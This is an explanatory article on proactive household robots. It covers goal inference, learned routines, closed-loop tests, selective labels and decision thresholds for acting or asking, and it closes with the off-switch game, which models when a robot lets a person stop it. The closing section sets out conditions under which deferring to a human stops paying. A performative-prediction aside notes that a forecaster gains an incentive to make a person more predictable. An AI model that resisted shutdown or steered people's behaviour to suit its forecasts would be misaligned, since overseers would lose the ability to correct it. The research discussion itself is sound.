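Taking the minimum makes an opportunity large only if the trouble is serious and the robot can help. At eleven Ruth is comfortable, so the desirability of her current state is 1 and the reactive score is 0. Suppose the free run leads to a state of desirability 0.2 at two o'clock, and a glass of water now would raise this to 0.9. The anticipatory score is then min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8, so the robot brings the glass even though Ruth does not intend to drink anything.

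The system is in equilibrium when no action has a score above zero. Otherwise the robot chooses the highest-scoring action, which may be one to carry out later.

*Two ways to make your robot proactive* combines equilibrium maintenance with the shortest-plan rule. In the hiking example, the sky is clouding over, and two steps ahead the hiker will be outdoors in either rain (desirability 0.4) or hail (0). Under the shortest-plan rule, the robot would tell the hiker that everything is packed, while under equilibrium maintenance it would warn about the weather. The warning scores 1.0 and the message 0.5, so the robot gives the warning. The robot would have sent the hiker out into the rain or hail if it had used only the shortest-plan rule, and would have given the warning but left the hiker to do the packing if it had used only equilibrium maintenance.

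To compare the two proposals, the system has to put them on the same scale. When it recognises an intention, it temporarily lowers the desirability of the current state and raises that of the state its help would bring about, both by amounts fixed in advance. Earlier in the example, fetching the water bottle outscores cleaning the breakfast dishes by 0.5 to 0.4, but according to the paper, a stronger dislike of dirty dishes would have reversed the order.

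The combined system has run only in simulation, and the paper assumes that the free run and the desirability function are already available. For Ruth, someone has to write down how her fluid level changes over a warm day and how bad each level is. The method treats each future as either possible or impossible, without probabilities, so a remote chance of hail counts as much in the type 5 score as near certainty. Type 6 counts only as much trouble as the best possible future contains. Neither type provides a confidence threshold. The paper suggests that probabilistic models of how the state evolves could be learned in future work.

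### A memory in plain words

A vision-language model, like the one behind AToM-Bot, doesn't need a handwritten model of the home because it already has a lot of general knowledge about what people do with bowls and mugs. But habits differ, and a picture of someone setting out a mug doesn't show whether that person usually wants coffee or hot water for tea.

*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a written memory of one person's routine. The memory is a finite-state machine, a set of phases, such as preparing a meal and then eating it, with rules for moving between them. Each phase pairs triggers with actions, such as "person pours cereal" with "bring the milk". The same sight can call for different help in different phases. An empty bowl on the desk may mean that the robot should bring cereal or clear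 the bowl away.

During the day, the vision-language model receives the memory, five camera frames covering the last eight seconds, and the instruction "Proactively help the user before they ask." About once a second, it outputs either a task or a decision to do nothing. A separate model turns the task into movements of a robot arm. In the evening, the vision-language model reviews 200 frames from the day, looks for things the person did without help, and rewrites the memory. This takes about a minute and involves no retraining.

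The robot must not touch an object that the person is holding, so it can't put the cereal away while they are pouring it. In one run, the model's rewrite instead used the person reaching for the milk as the cue to put the cereal away.

For the main test, Lee and colleagues recorded one person's breakfast at a desk for about four minutes on each of five days. They labelled each second of video with one of six tasks or with "no action". The table shows the model's F1 scores on the fifth day without a memory, with a simple list of triggers and actions, and with a memory organised into phases.

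| Task | No memory | List | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring cereal | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Bring milk | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Put cereal away | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Put milk away | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Put bowl away | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Throw away used wipe | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

Memory makes little difference for the used wipe, which is obviously rubbish, but a huge difference for the milk, because the robot has to know what this person does after pouring cereal. The phases help most with clearing up. With one version of the list, the model kept proposing milk during the meal because "person holds the bowl" had become a trigger for it.

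The memory also made the robot propose tasks at the wrong time more often. On the first day, it proposed a task in about 10% of the seconds when no action was needed. By the fifth day, this had risen to 26%, compared with 15% for the model without a memory. Over the same period, the average delay between the right moment for a task and the robot's first proposal fell from about five seconds to one.

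Lee and colleagues also tested what happens when the routine changes. They switched a robot with five days of memories of a cereal routine to a routine with vitamins, water and cola. On the first day, it found fewer of the right tasks than a robot with no memory. After one evening's revision, it did about as well as a robot that had learned the new routine from scratch. When the change was from vitamins to cereal, the robot took until the third day to catch up.

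In separate trials of the arm, the robot completed 41 of 60 attempts. It brought the milk in only 3 of 10. The prediction results are promising, but they come from one person at one desk. The robot also forecasts only seconds ahead, which helps it fetch the milk but doesn't let it prepare anything in advance.

### GAP

Patel and Chernova's GAP (short for grounding, anticipation and planning) combines goal inference with learned routines, and it can prepare up to an hour ahead. Its only input is a log of when each object moved, from where and to where. It turns this log into actions in five steps.

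1. **Naming the goals.** A language model reads each day's log, divides it into episodes and gives each episode a name, such as "wash dinner dishes". It can merge names that mean the same thing or change one that no longer fits, so "cereal for breakfast" becomes "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after a few days of oatmeal. Nobody has to supply a list of goals in advance.
2. **Learning how the person pursues each goal.** For every goal, GAP builds a task graph. Each node is a movement, such as milk to the table, with its usual time after the start of the episode. The links between nodes carry the probability that one movement follows another.
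3. **Inferring the current goal.** GAP maintains 1,000 guesses, or particles, about which goals are under way and how far each has got. When Ruth moves something, each particle is weighted by how well it explains the movement, which may continue an open goal, begin a new one or be unclear. Particles that explain it badly tend to disappear, and GAP copies the better ones. This particle filter approximates Bayes' rule when the possible combinations are too numerous to list.
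4. **Predicting the next goal.** A transformer looks at the sequence of named episodes and predicts which goal will come next and when it will start, to the nearest ten minutes.
5. **Choosing what to do.** The planner collects possible movements for the current and upcoming goals and discards those below the confidence threshold. It scores the rest on whether the necessary earlier steps are complete, whether the time is right, and how often the resident has accepted that placement before.

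Suppose that at half past seven the transformer predicts Ruth will start her breakfast at eight. In the task graph for breakfast, the mug usually goes to the coffee machine, so the robot may put it there. If she then takes out a teapot, particles with a tea goal gain weight, and the planner changes its proposals. If she puts the mug back in the cupboard, the robot does not move it again that day and lowers its estimate of how welcome the placement is. Forecasts of upcoming goals are less reliable than inferences about current ones, because the robot has to identify the right goal before it can get the movement right.

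Patel and Chernova use a low confidence threshold of 0.1, so the planner will consider a movement with an estimated one-in-ten chance of being right, although a poor score for timing or acceptance can still count against it. The lead-time limit for each action starts at 30 minutes. It grows by 1⅔ minutes after a successful placement and shrinks by 3⅓ minutes after one that the resident reverses or overrides. The limit stays steady on average when one placement in three fails, which is the rate the designers aim for. If Ruth almost never moves anything back, the robot acts earlier and earlier until she does so more often or the limit reaches two hours.

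That rule may be sensible for mugs, which Ruth can return to the cupboard in a few seconds, but it would be a bad one for cooking an egg. GAP retrains every five days and gives recent behaviour more weight, so it can follow gradual changes in her habits. But it has no equivalent of the desirability function, so it has no more basis than SLaTe-PRO for bringing her the glass of water at eleven.

### Hunger, mood and changes of mind

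The hidden state in Patel and Chernova's scheme includes hunger, tiredness, other people and outside events. The robot can't observe it, so it can only average over the hidden states consistent with its record. Suppose Ruth is hungry on half of all days, and makes lunch at noon on 90% of those days and 20% of the others. If nothing in the record distinguishes the days when she is hungry, the robot predicts lunch with a probability of 0.55 every day. Another year of data would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 0 or 1.

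The robot can observe signs of some parts of the hidden state. A late breakfast makes an early lunch less likely, and a camera may detect a yawn. The robot can also ask Ruth, but this only works for states she notices, such as hunger.

Mood is harder to account for, because it can change what Ruth wants without changing what she does beforehand. On most afternoons she may like the robot to put out the chessboard, but on the anniversary of her husband's death she may want nobody to touch it. A model trained on a few weeks of her afternoons has no data from that date.

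When Ruth changes her mind, the robot finds out only afterwards. The shortest-plan rule assumes that people are rational, meaning that they take an action if they know it leads to one of their goals, and this leaves little room for hesitation. GAP closes a goal when the expected steps fail to appear for long enough. Lee and colleagues report that their robot sometimes acts when the person briefly handles an object and then does nothing with it. They think it should often ask in such cases, but their system has no way to do so. If Ruth takes out a filter paper, then remembers that she has to fast for a blood test and stops to wonder what time the appointment is, the probability of coffee based on her record is still 0.97.

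## Why do forecasts get worse once the robot acts on them?

If the robot only predicts that Ruth will have coffee, and she then remembers her blood test, the wrong forecast doesn't affect her. If it has already put the mug on the coffee machine, she has to put the mug away. The robot's next forecast is also harder, because it starts from a kitchen in a state that Ruth never leaves it in herself.

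The usual test of a forecaster leaves out these consequences. Researchers record how objects move around a home, have the software predict the next movements, and check the predictions against the record, which stays the same whatever the software predicts. Patel and colleagues tested SLaTe-PRO this way on the HOMER+ set of routines, and *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (2026) still uses the same method. In closed-loop evaluation, the robot acts on its predictions, and the resident reacts to the resulting changes in the home.

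### What a replay leaves out

Patel and Chernova derive two reasons why a robot can do well in a replay and badly in a home. One is that its mistakes lead to more mistakes. In their model, the robot starts by getting a fraction ε₀ of its steps wrong. Each mistake moves the home further from the states in the training data, which adds k to the error rate. The robot gets every step wrong once it has made S mistakes:

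S = (1 − ε₀) / k

If ε₀ is 0.1 and k is 0.01, the robot gets everything wrong after 90 mistakes. Patel and Chernova's bound gives at least a 95% chance that this happens within about 1,350 steps. In a replay, the same robot would keep getting one prediction in ten wrong, because each prediction starts from the record, with every object where Ruth left it.

The model assumes that nobody corrects the robot's mistakes. Ruth puts misplaced mugs back, which returns the kitchen to a state the robot has encountered before, so a real decline in forecast accuracy could level off early. The proof shows that errors can compound, but measuring how much they do requires an experiment.

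The other reason is that a robot's help can change what the person does, even if the robot makes no mistakes. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may find time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A robot that learned from her old breakfasts isn't ready to help with the omelette. Replaying the recorded breakfasts can't reveal this problem, because she always makes scrambled eggs in them.

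### Three households with a resident who reacts

Patel and Chernova measured the gap by running several robots in the three simulated households of HOMER+, which follow synthetic routines. For the original HOMER data, *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022) combined crowdsourced daily schedules with crowdsourced scripts for activities such as brushing teeth or having lunch. Patel and colleagues then added variations to 17 of the 24 activities, so that a resident sometimes has oatmeal instead of cereal.

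The experiment used two kinds of simulated resident. The scripted user follows the HOMER+ routine, skips any move the robot has already made, and otherwise fetches each object from wherever the robot left it. The language-model user has the same routine, but uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to choose how to react when the robot does something unplanned. The model uses the day's log and the plan for the next two hours to choose whether to accept the robot's move, undo it, or redirect the object to where the resident needs it. If the robot leaves a cereal bowl on the counter, the scripted user carries it to the dining table at the usual time, while the language-model user might make the cereal on the counter.

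Patel and Chernova score the robots on three measures. Suppose Ruth would move 100 objects in a day without a robot. The robot makes 25 of those moves for her. It makes another 5 moves that she undoes, with one extra move each. It also leaves 10 objects in the wrong place, and she has to fetch them from there. She makes the other 65 moves as usual.

- Net actions saved are the skipped moves minus the extra ones, as a share of the moves she would have made alone. Here that is (25 − 5) / 100, or 20%.
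- Perturbed actions are the moves that she has to make from an unexpected place, here 10%.
- For the F1 score, skipped moves count as successes, undone and perturbed moves as false alarms, and moves made as usual as misses. Precision is 25/40, recall is 25/90, and F1 is 0.38.

The table shows the results with the language-model user. Besides SLaTe-PRO and GAP, it includes STREAK, a 2025 system designed to adapt as a household's habits change; GPT-4o-mini, which chooses the robot's moves by itself; and an oracle, which knows every future move and acts one ten-minute step ahead.

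| Robot | F1 in a replay | F1 in the closed loop | Net actions saved | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | not reported | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | not reported | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle | not reported | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK did better than SLaTe-PRO in the replay, but in the closed loop it gave the resident about 160 extra moves for every 100 she would have made without it. This happened even though Patel and Chernova had capped it at two moves per step with this user and ruled out some physically impossible placements. They added these limits because its behaviour was otherwise too far out of control to report.

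The oracle saves only 44.4% because people often move several things within the same ten minutes, and the robot can't get ahead of all of them. Its F1 score is also lower than SLaTe-PRO's replay score, so the two columns should be compared with care. Any correct prediction counts in the replay, but the closed loop counts only moves that the resident no longer has to make. This stricter measure accounts for part of SLaTe-PRO's fall from 0.634 to 0.216. The net savings are better evidence that something went wrong. SLaTe-PRO saved 2.1% of moves on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points between households, so it can't have helped anyone much.

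All the robots did better with the scripted user, who never puts anything back. SLaTe-PRO saved 16.6% of moves, STREAK 20.3%, GAP 30.8% and the oracle 51.3%, although STREAK also perturbed 48.3%. GAP copes better than the others partly because it reasons about goals, and Ruth is still making breakfast even if she fetches her bowl from an odd place. GAP also avoids repeating a move she has just reversed.

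Even GAP is less reliable when it acts early. With the language-model user, 53% of its moves to prepare for a future goal were right, compared with 62% of its moves to help with the current goal. With the scripted user, the figures were 64% and 80%. Preparation made up about a quarter of its moves with the language-model user and about a third with the scripted one. This comparison is probably the experiment's most useful result for a robot that has to choose between helping now and preparing ahead, because both kinds of move came from the same system in the same homes.

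The residents are still simulated, and there are only three households. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users, who may get tired of the robot or switch it off. The experiment also counts every move equally, although Ruth would much rather carry a mug than bend down for a saucepan. It tests how robots cope with their own mistakes and with a resident who reacts to them. But the residents never take up new goals, such as making the omelette, so it barely tests the effect of freeing someone's time.

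### Learning from its own moves

The robots in this experiment retrained every five days on all events so far, including their own actions, which can reinforce errors. Suppose the robot wrongly puts Ruth's book on the sofa one afternoon, and she leaves it there because she doesn't need it. The log now records that the book moved to the sofa in the afternoon. If the model learns from the log without separating Ruth's moves from the robot's, it will give a higher probability to the book belonging there, and the robot will move it there again.

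To find out how much this matters, Patel and Chernova repeated the test with the scripted user and robots that only watched until the last five days, so their training data contained none of their own moves. SLaTe-PRO then saved 24.2% of moves, up from 16.6%, and GAP saved 36.1%, up from 30.8%. But GAP also perturbed more moves (16.0%, up from 10.1%), and STREAK saved almost nothing. Data that includes the robot's own moves therefore seems to be useful even though it is contaminated.

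When Patel and Chernova deleted the moves that the scripted user rejected and trained on the rest, net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed moves rose by 19.1 points. They suspect that deleting the mistakes makes the training data less like the home where the robot works. The robot still makes mistakes there, and Ruth still responds to them. If the robot deletes the evening when it put her glasses in the bathroom, it also loses a chance to learn what she does when they are there.

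### The outcome nobody sees

Patel and Chernova can count the moves the robot saved a simulated resident because she follows a script, so they know what she would have done without it. They couldn't count the moves saved for Ruth in the same way, because she doesn't follow a script.

Suppose her robot makes a forecast on 100 mornings. On 60 of them it predicts that she will run short of fluid by two o'clock, so it brings her a glass at eleven, and she never runs short. On the other 40 it leaves her alone, and she runs short on 8. The log doesn't show how often she would have run short on the 60 mornings without the glass. It might have been 48, which would make the robot an excellent forecaster, or only 12, the same one in five as on the other 40, which would make its forecasts worthless.

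This is a case of selective labels, in which someone's decision determines which outcomes, or "labels", are recorded. In the bail example from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, and judges don't release defendants at random. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but a similar problem has been known in medicine since at least 1983. Doctors who give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having a disease can misjudge how accurate their first test was. As D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for the evaluation come from the decision system that we want to improve.

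Methods for correcting a skewed sample usually assume that every kind of case had some chance of being included. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable when the people deciding always treat some cases the same way. If the robot brings water on every warm morning, its log contains no warm mornings without water, and reweighting the recorded mornings cannot make up for the missing ones.

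### Forecasts that change what they forecast

When the robot brings Ruth water, it also changes her afternoon. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank thinks a customer is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

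Ruth's coffee can work the same way. Suppose that without a robot she has coffee on 60% of mornings and tea on the rest. The more confident the robot is of coffee, the more often it sets out the coffee things, and sometimes she goes along with it. To borrow the arithmetic of a biased coin from Perdomo and colleagues, let

actual rate = 60% + 0.3 × (forecast − 50%)

A forecast of 60% produces coffee on 63% of mornings. After retraining, the forecast is 63% and the actual rate is 63.9%. The two soon settle at about 64.3%, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. The forecast is now exactly right, but only about a Ruth who has the robot in her kitchen. (A forecast of 75% would have an even lower average squared error, because it would make her more predictable, which gives a robot that minimises this error an incentive to change her.)

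Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the model's influence is small enough and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. Otherwise, it may never settle. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about models with a strong influence. Even a small part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as a lasting taste for coffee, can still guide retraining, so retraining doesn't have to lock in the robot's initial forecasts.

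When the robot brings Ruth a glass of water, it prevents the shortage it forecast and so removes evidence it needs for later forecasts. Suppose the robot is an excellent forecaster, and Ruth would run short on 48 of the 60 mornings without its help. Because it brings water, its recent record shows no shortages on those mornings. After retraining on that record, it predicts that she will be fine and stops bringing water. She runs short again, and after the next retraining the robot resumes bringing water.

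*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this cycle for medical risk scores. If people respond strongly enough to the score, successive versions eventually alternate between two values. If they respond more weakly, the score converges on a value that predicts its own effect. This can also be bad, as *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows with a hypothetical patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score could settle at 30% and prompt a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30% instead of lowering it to 10%.

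A household robot can log every glass it brings, whereas medical records may not show that a doctor intervened because of a score. If the robot brings a glass on some mornings and not on others, it can learn a separate rate for each kind of morning.

### Withholding help at random

The robot can test its forecasts by occasionally not acting on them. Of the 60 mornings when it forecasts a shortage, it picks 12 at random and doesn't bring the early glass. If its forecasts are worthless, Ruth should run short on two or three of the 12. If she instead runs short on 9, the estimated rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 47% to 91%. That interval is high enough to rule out worthless forecasts, but too wide to set a confidence threshold precisely.

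The robot has to choose at random when to hold back. If it held back only when its forecast was less certain, the mornings without water would tend to be cooler ones, and it would learn little about the warm ones. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where researchers can't just use the patients who received a score but no treatment. They have to deliberately set aside a group, called a holdout set.

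Gathering this evidence puts the people in that group at a disadvantage. In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example, a score identifies pregnant women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, so that doctors can prescribe aspirin. Women in the holdout set get ordinary care without the score, so more of them are likely to develop the condition. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this is still better than the alternatives, which leave everyone with inaccurate scores. They also prove that a well-chosen holdout set can keep the total cost from growing faster than the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean about four times the cost.

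Some of these drawbacks seem smaller in Ruth's flat. She gives up the early glass on some mornings, but she, rather than a stranger, benefits from better forecasts on others. The robot can also fall back on reactive assistance. If it skips the glass at eleven and she hasn't drunk anything by two, it brings her one then, so the test delays her drink by a few hours on nine days. But the test covers only one person, and the burden per case is highest when there are few cases. Collecting 60 such mornings may take a whole summer.

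Random withholding is appropriate for help that is nearly as useful when it comes late, such as setting out a mug, fetching slippers or, for someone in reasonable health, bringing a drink. It isn't appropriate for the evening tablets, and a robot shouldn't keep quiet about a pan on the stove to find out whether Ruth would have noticed it.

Even in harmless cases, the test measures something slightly different from what Ruth would do without a robot. If the robot usually brings a glass at eleven, she may have stopped pouring her own. On a morning when it doesn't bring one, she is then more likely to drink too little than she was before she had the robot, so the early glass looks more necessary than it used to be. To find out how she would manage alone, the robot would have to leave her without the early glass until her old habits returned.

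## When is it worth acting before being asked?

Suppose Ruth's robot has withheld enough glasses of water to learn that its forecasts are right 75% of the time. That is probably good enough for bringing her water, because a needless glass does hardly any harm. But the same accuracy would be too low for choosing which of her old letters to throw away, because a mistake would do much more harm.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. A household robot can use the same simple method to decide whether to wait, ask or act.

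### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the need will arise. Let g be the extra benefit of early help over reactive help, c the loss from needless help, and k the loss from asking a question. The table gives the value of each option compared with waiting.

| Option | If the need arises | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | g − k | −k |
| Act | g | −c |

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives

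value of acting = p × g − (1 − p) × c

value of asking = p × g − k

Let p be the probability that the person wants the robot to act, g the benefit of acting when they do, c the harm of acting when they don't, and k the burden of asking first. Acting is better than waiting when p is above c/(c + g). Asking is better than waiting when p is above k/g, and better than acting when p is below 1 − k/c. If k is more than gc/(g + c), no value of p meets both conditions for asking, so the robot should never ask.

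Horvitz starts from four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not and the user having the goal or not. Here g is the difference acting makes to utility when the user has the goal, and c is the difference it makes when she doesn't.

### Tea and the stairs

The robot predicts that Ruth will want tea at four. Having it ready is pleasant but not important, so g is 2. An unwanted cup interrupts her and leaves her with tea to pour away, so c is 3. The bother of being asked counts as 0.5. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter. If the robot can't ask, it should make the tea when p, the probability that she wants it, is above 0.6. If it can ask, it should do so when p is between 0.25 and 0.83, and make the tea without asking only when p is higher. At p = 0.7, acting is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9.

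Now suppose Ruth has left a shopping bag at the top of the stairs to her front door. If she is going to trip over it, moving it beforehand is worth far more than helping her up afterwards, so g is 60. If she left it there to take out with her, moving it means she has to look for it, so c is again 3. The robot should move the bag when the probability that she will trip is above 3/63, or about 0.05.

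No single confidence threshold suits both cases. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would leave the bag on the stairs even when a fall was as likely as not, but if the threshold were lowered to 0.05, it would make tea when Ruth almost certainly didn't want any.

The value of g also depends on how well the robot helps reactively. If it can serve tea three minutes after Ruth asks, having a cup ready might be worth only 0.5. The threshold for acting then rises to 0.86, and asking a question does as much harm as it could ever do good, so it is never worthwhile. Reactive help is therefore the better default when delay does little harm, and a faster robot has less reason to anticipate.

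LookOut let its users set the utilities themselves, or just the two thresholds for asking and acting. Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly implicitly assumes some set of utilities. The threshold of 0.1 in GAP, Patel and Chernova's system, would on its own imply that a well-placed object does nine times as much good as a misplaced one does harm. That ratio seems high even for an everyday object such as a mug, although GAP has other checks besides the threshold.

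### Making mistakes cheaper

The expected-value rule is one of Horvitz's twelve principles, and the other eleven can be read as ways to improve its inputs. Automation should offer real value over what people can do by hand, which raises g. A system should account for its uncertainty about the user's goals, remember recent interactions and keep learning, all of which improve its estimate of p. Efficient dialogue lowers k. The rest mostly lower c: good timing, easy ways to start and stop the service, limits on the harm from wrong guesses, help no more precise than the evidence allows, results the user can refine, and good manners.

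When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, after a wait that was longer the more likely the user was to want help. Ruth's robot could similarly fill the kettle when it isn't sure whether she wants tea. Suppose a full kettle is worth 1 if she wants tea and −0.2 if she doesn't. Filling it is then worthwhile once the probability that she wants tea reaches about 0.17, and it is the best option until 0.375, above which asking is better.

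The threshold for acting also changes during the day. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is worse when the person is concentrating, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help is worse when the person is in a hurry, which lowers it. If Ruth is on the phone to her daughter and c rises to 8, while the penalty for asking a question stays at 0.5, the robot needs a probability above 0.94 to bring tea without asking, up from 0.83. LookOut also delayed its offers. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they wanted help with scheduling, and found that this time increased with the length of the message, up to a limit.

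### When the answer is wrong or late

So far, the value of asking assumes that Ruth answers correctly and in time. Let r be the share of real needs for which a question still leads to the full benefit. Asking is then worth r × p × g − k, and it is the best option when p lies between

k / (r × g) and (c − k) / (c + (1 − r) × g)

With r at 1 and k at 0.5, the robot would ask about the bag on the stairs at any probability between 0.008 and 0.83. Asking across that whole range is clearly wrong if Ruth is already walking towards the bag. If one question in ten gets no answer in time, the upper limit falls to 0.28. If half get no answer in time, it falls to 0.08, and above that the robot should move the bag without asking.

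Asking Ruth whether she wants water gives only weak evidence about whether she needs it. At eleven she isn't thirsty, so she may decline a glass that she will need by two. Suppose she would say yes on only half of the mornings when she is going to run short of water. With the same g, c and k as for tea, the range for asking shrinks from 0.25–0.83 to 0.5–0.625. Whether the robot may bring the glass anyway is a moral question that this arithmetic can't settle.

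### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule uses a single penalty for needless help, which is hard to set for mistakes that nobody can undo. If the robot throws away a letter from Ruth's late husband, she can't get it back, and the robot had no way to know how much it mattered to her. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an assistant that will learn the person's true goal only after some delay. Until then, its best policy balances expected reward against staying able to serve the other goals she might have. Under this policy, the robot would put the letters in a box by the door instead of throwing them away.

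An assistant that helps with one goal can also make another unreachable. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two methods in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. One picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best plan for it. The other chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable, the second method keeps both reachable. But it failed in the one problem where the goal estimates were inaccurate, while the random method sometimes helped.

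Waiting can also give the robot better evidence. At half past three it is 70% sure that Ruth will want tea, but by ten to four she may have taken out the teapot, which would confirm it. Suppose that starting late reduces the benefit by only 0.5. The robot is now comparing acting at once with acting later on better evidence, so 0.5 replaces g in the formula, and the threshold for acting at half past three rises from 0.6 to 0.86.

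Burdens can also add up. Ruth may not mind the first question of the day, but by the tenth, k might be 1.5 instead of 0.5. For tea, asking is never worthwhile once k passes 1.2. A robot that applies the rule to each action separately will miss this. Patel and Chernova instead define a robot's worth over everything that happens, compared with a life without the robot, as the change in the value of the goals the person achieves minus the change in burdens. They list modelling those burdens as an open problem. They include the effort of dealing with the robot and the disturbance when it gets in the way, and they differ between people and situations. Someone may also enjoy a task that the robot could take over.

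Perhaps the largest gap in the robot's knowledge is how much Ruth values being left alone. Suppose she is 75% likely to want tea, and bringing an unwanted cup is worth either −1 or −9, with equal probability. Asking is worth 1 each afternoon. If the robot learned that the value was −1, it could just bring the tea, which is worth 1.25 on average. If it was −9, the robot would keep asking. Finding out is worth an average of 0.125 an afternoon, or 12.5 over a hundred afternoons, so one conversation about it in the first week would easily be worthwhile.

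### Assistance games

In the tea example, the robot gains by learning what Ruth cares about. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents a general model of assistance in which a person and an assistant take turns to act. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal. It tries to maximise her expected total reward, and it can choose to do nothing.

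Finding the best policy is very hard in general, even when every action has a predictable result. Fern and colleagues therefore study a simpler version in which the assistant offers one helpful action per turn. The person accepts the offer if it suits her goal, and otherwise carries on without losing anything. A policy that doesn't plan ahead does well here. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, it misses on average at most as many useful actions as there are bits of entropy in the goals, which is three for eight equally likely goals. Fern and colleagues also tested more general versions in two game-like environments and on a tool that helps people find folders on a computer, and these assistants substantially reduced users' effort.

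The guarantee depends on the assumption that unhelpful offers never hurt. In the simple rule, this means c is zero, so the threshold is also zero and the assistant may as well always offer something. In Ruth's flat, though, unhelpful offers can hurt. *NOPA* (2023), a simulated home assistant, scores an action by the expected chance that the person's goal is satisfied, minus the cost of the action. But that cost depends only on the action, so it is the same whether or not the person wanted the help.

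*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person, as well as the robot, as a player in a game. This kind of model is now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The robot's objective is always to do well by her, and it gets better at this as it learns what she wants. If it learns that she wants coffee, for example, it can serve her better, but it doesn't come to want coffee itself.

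Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. On her own she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50.

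The same reasoning applies to asking questions, giving demonstrations and correcting mistakes. Nobody has to program them in as separate goals, because they increase the shared reward.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to model when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can act without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

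Take the tea again, with p at 0.7. Acting directly is worth 0.5, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot proposes the tea and Ruth decides correctly, she gets the benefit of 2 on the 70% of occasions when she wants it and loses nothing on the others, so proposing is worth 1.4. The robot gains 0.9 by leaving the decision to her. In general, the gain from deferring is

gain = min(p × g, (1 − p) × c)

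This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out well or badly. A question is worth asking only if k is no larger than this gain. The off-switch game is the asking problem with k set to zero. The person's decision shows the robot whether the action is good, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value.

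### When deferring stops paying

The result requires a person who decides well. Suppose Ruth approves welcome tea only 60% of the time and unwelcome tea 40% of the time. Proposing is then worth 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 from acting directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about the value U of an action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

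gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. The second term is the value that would be lost if she overruled the robot at random.

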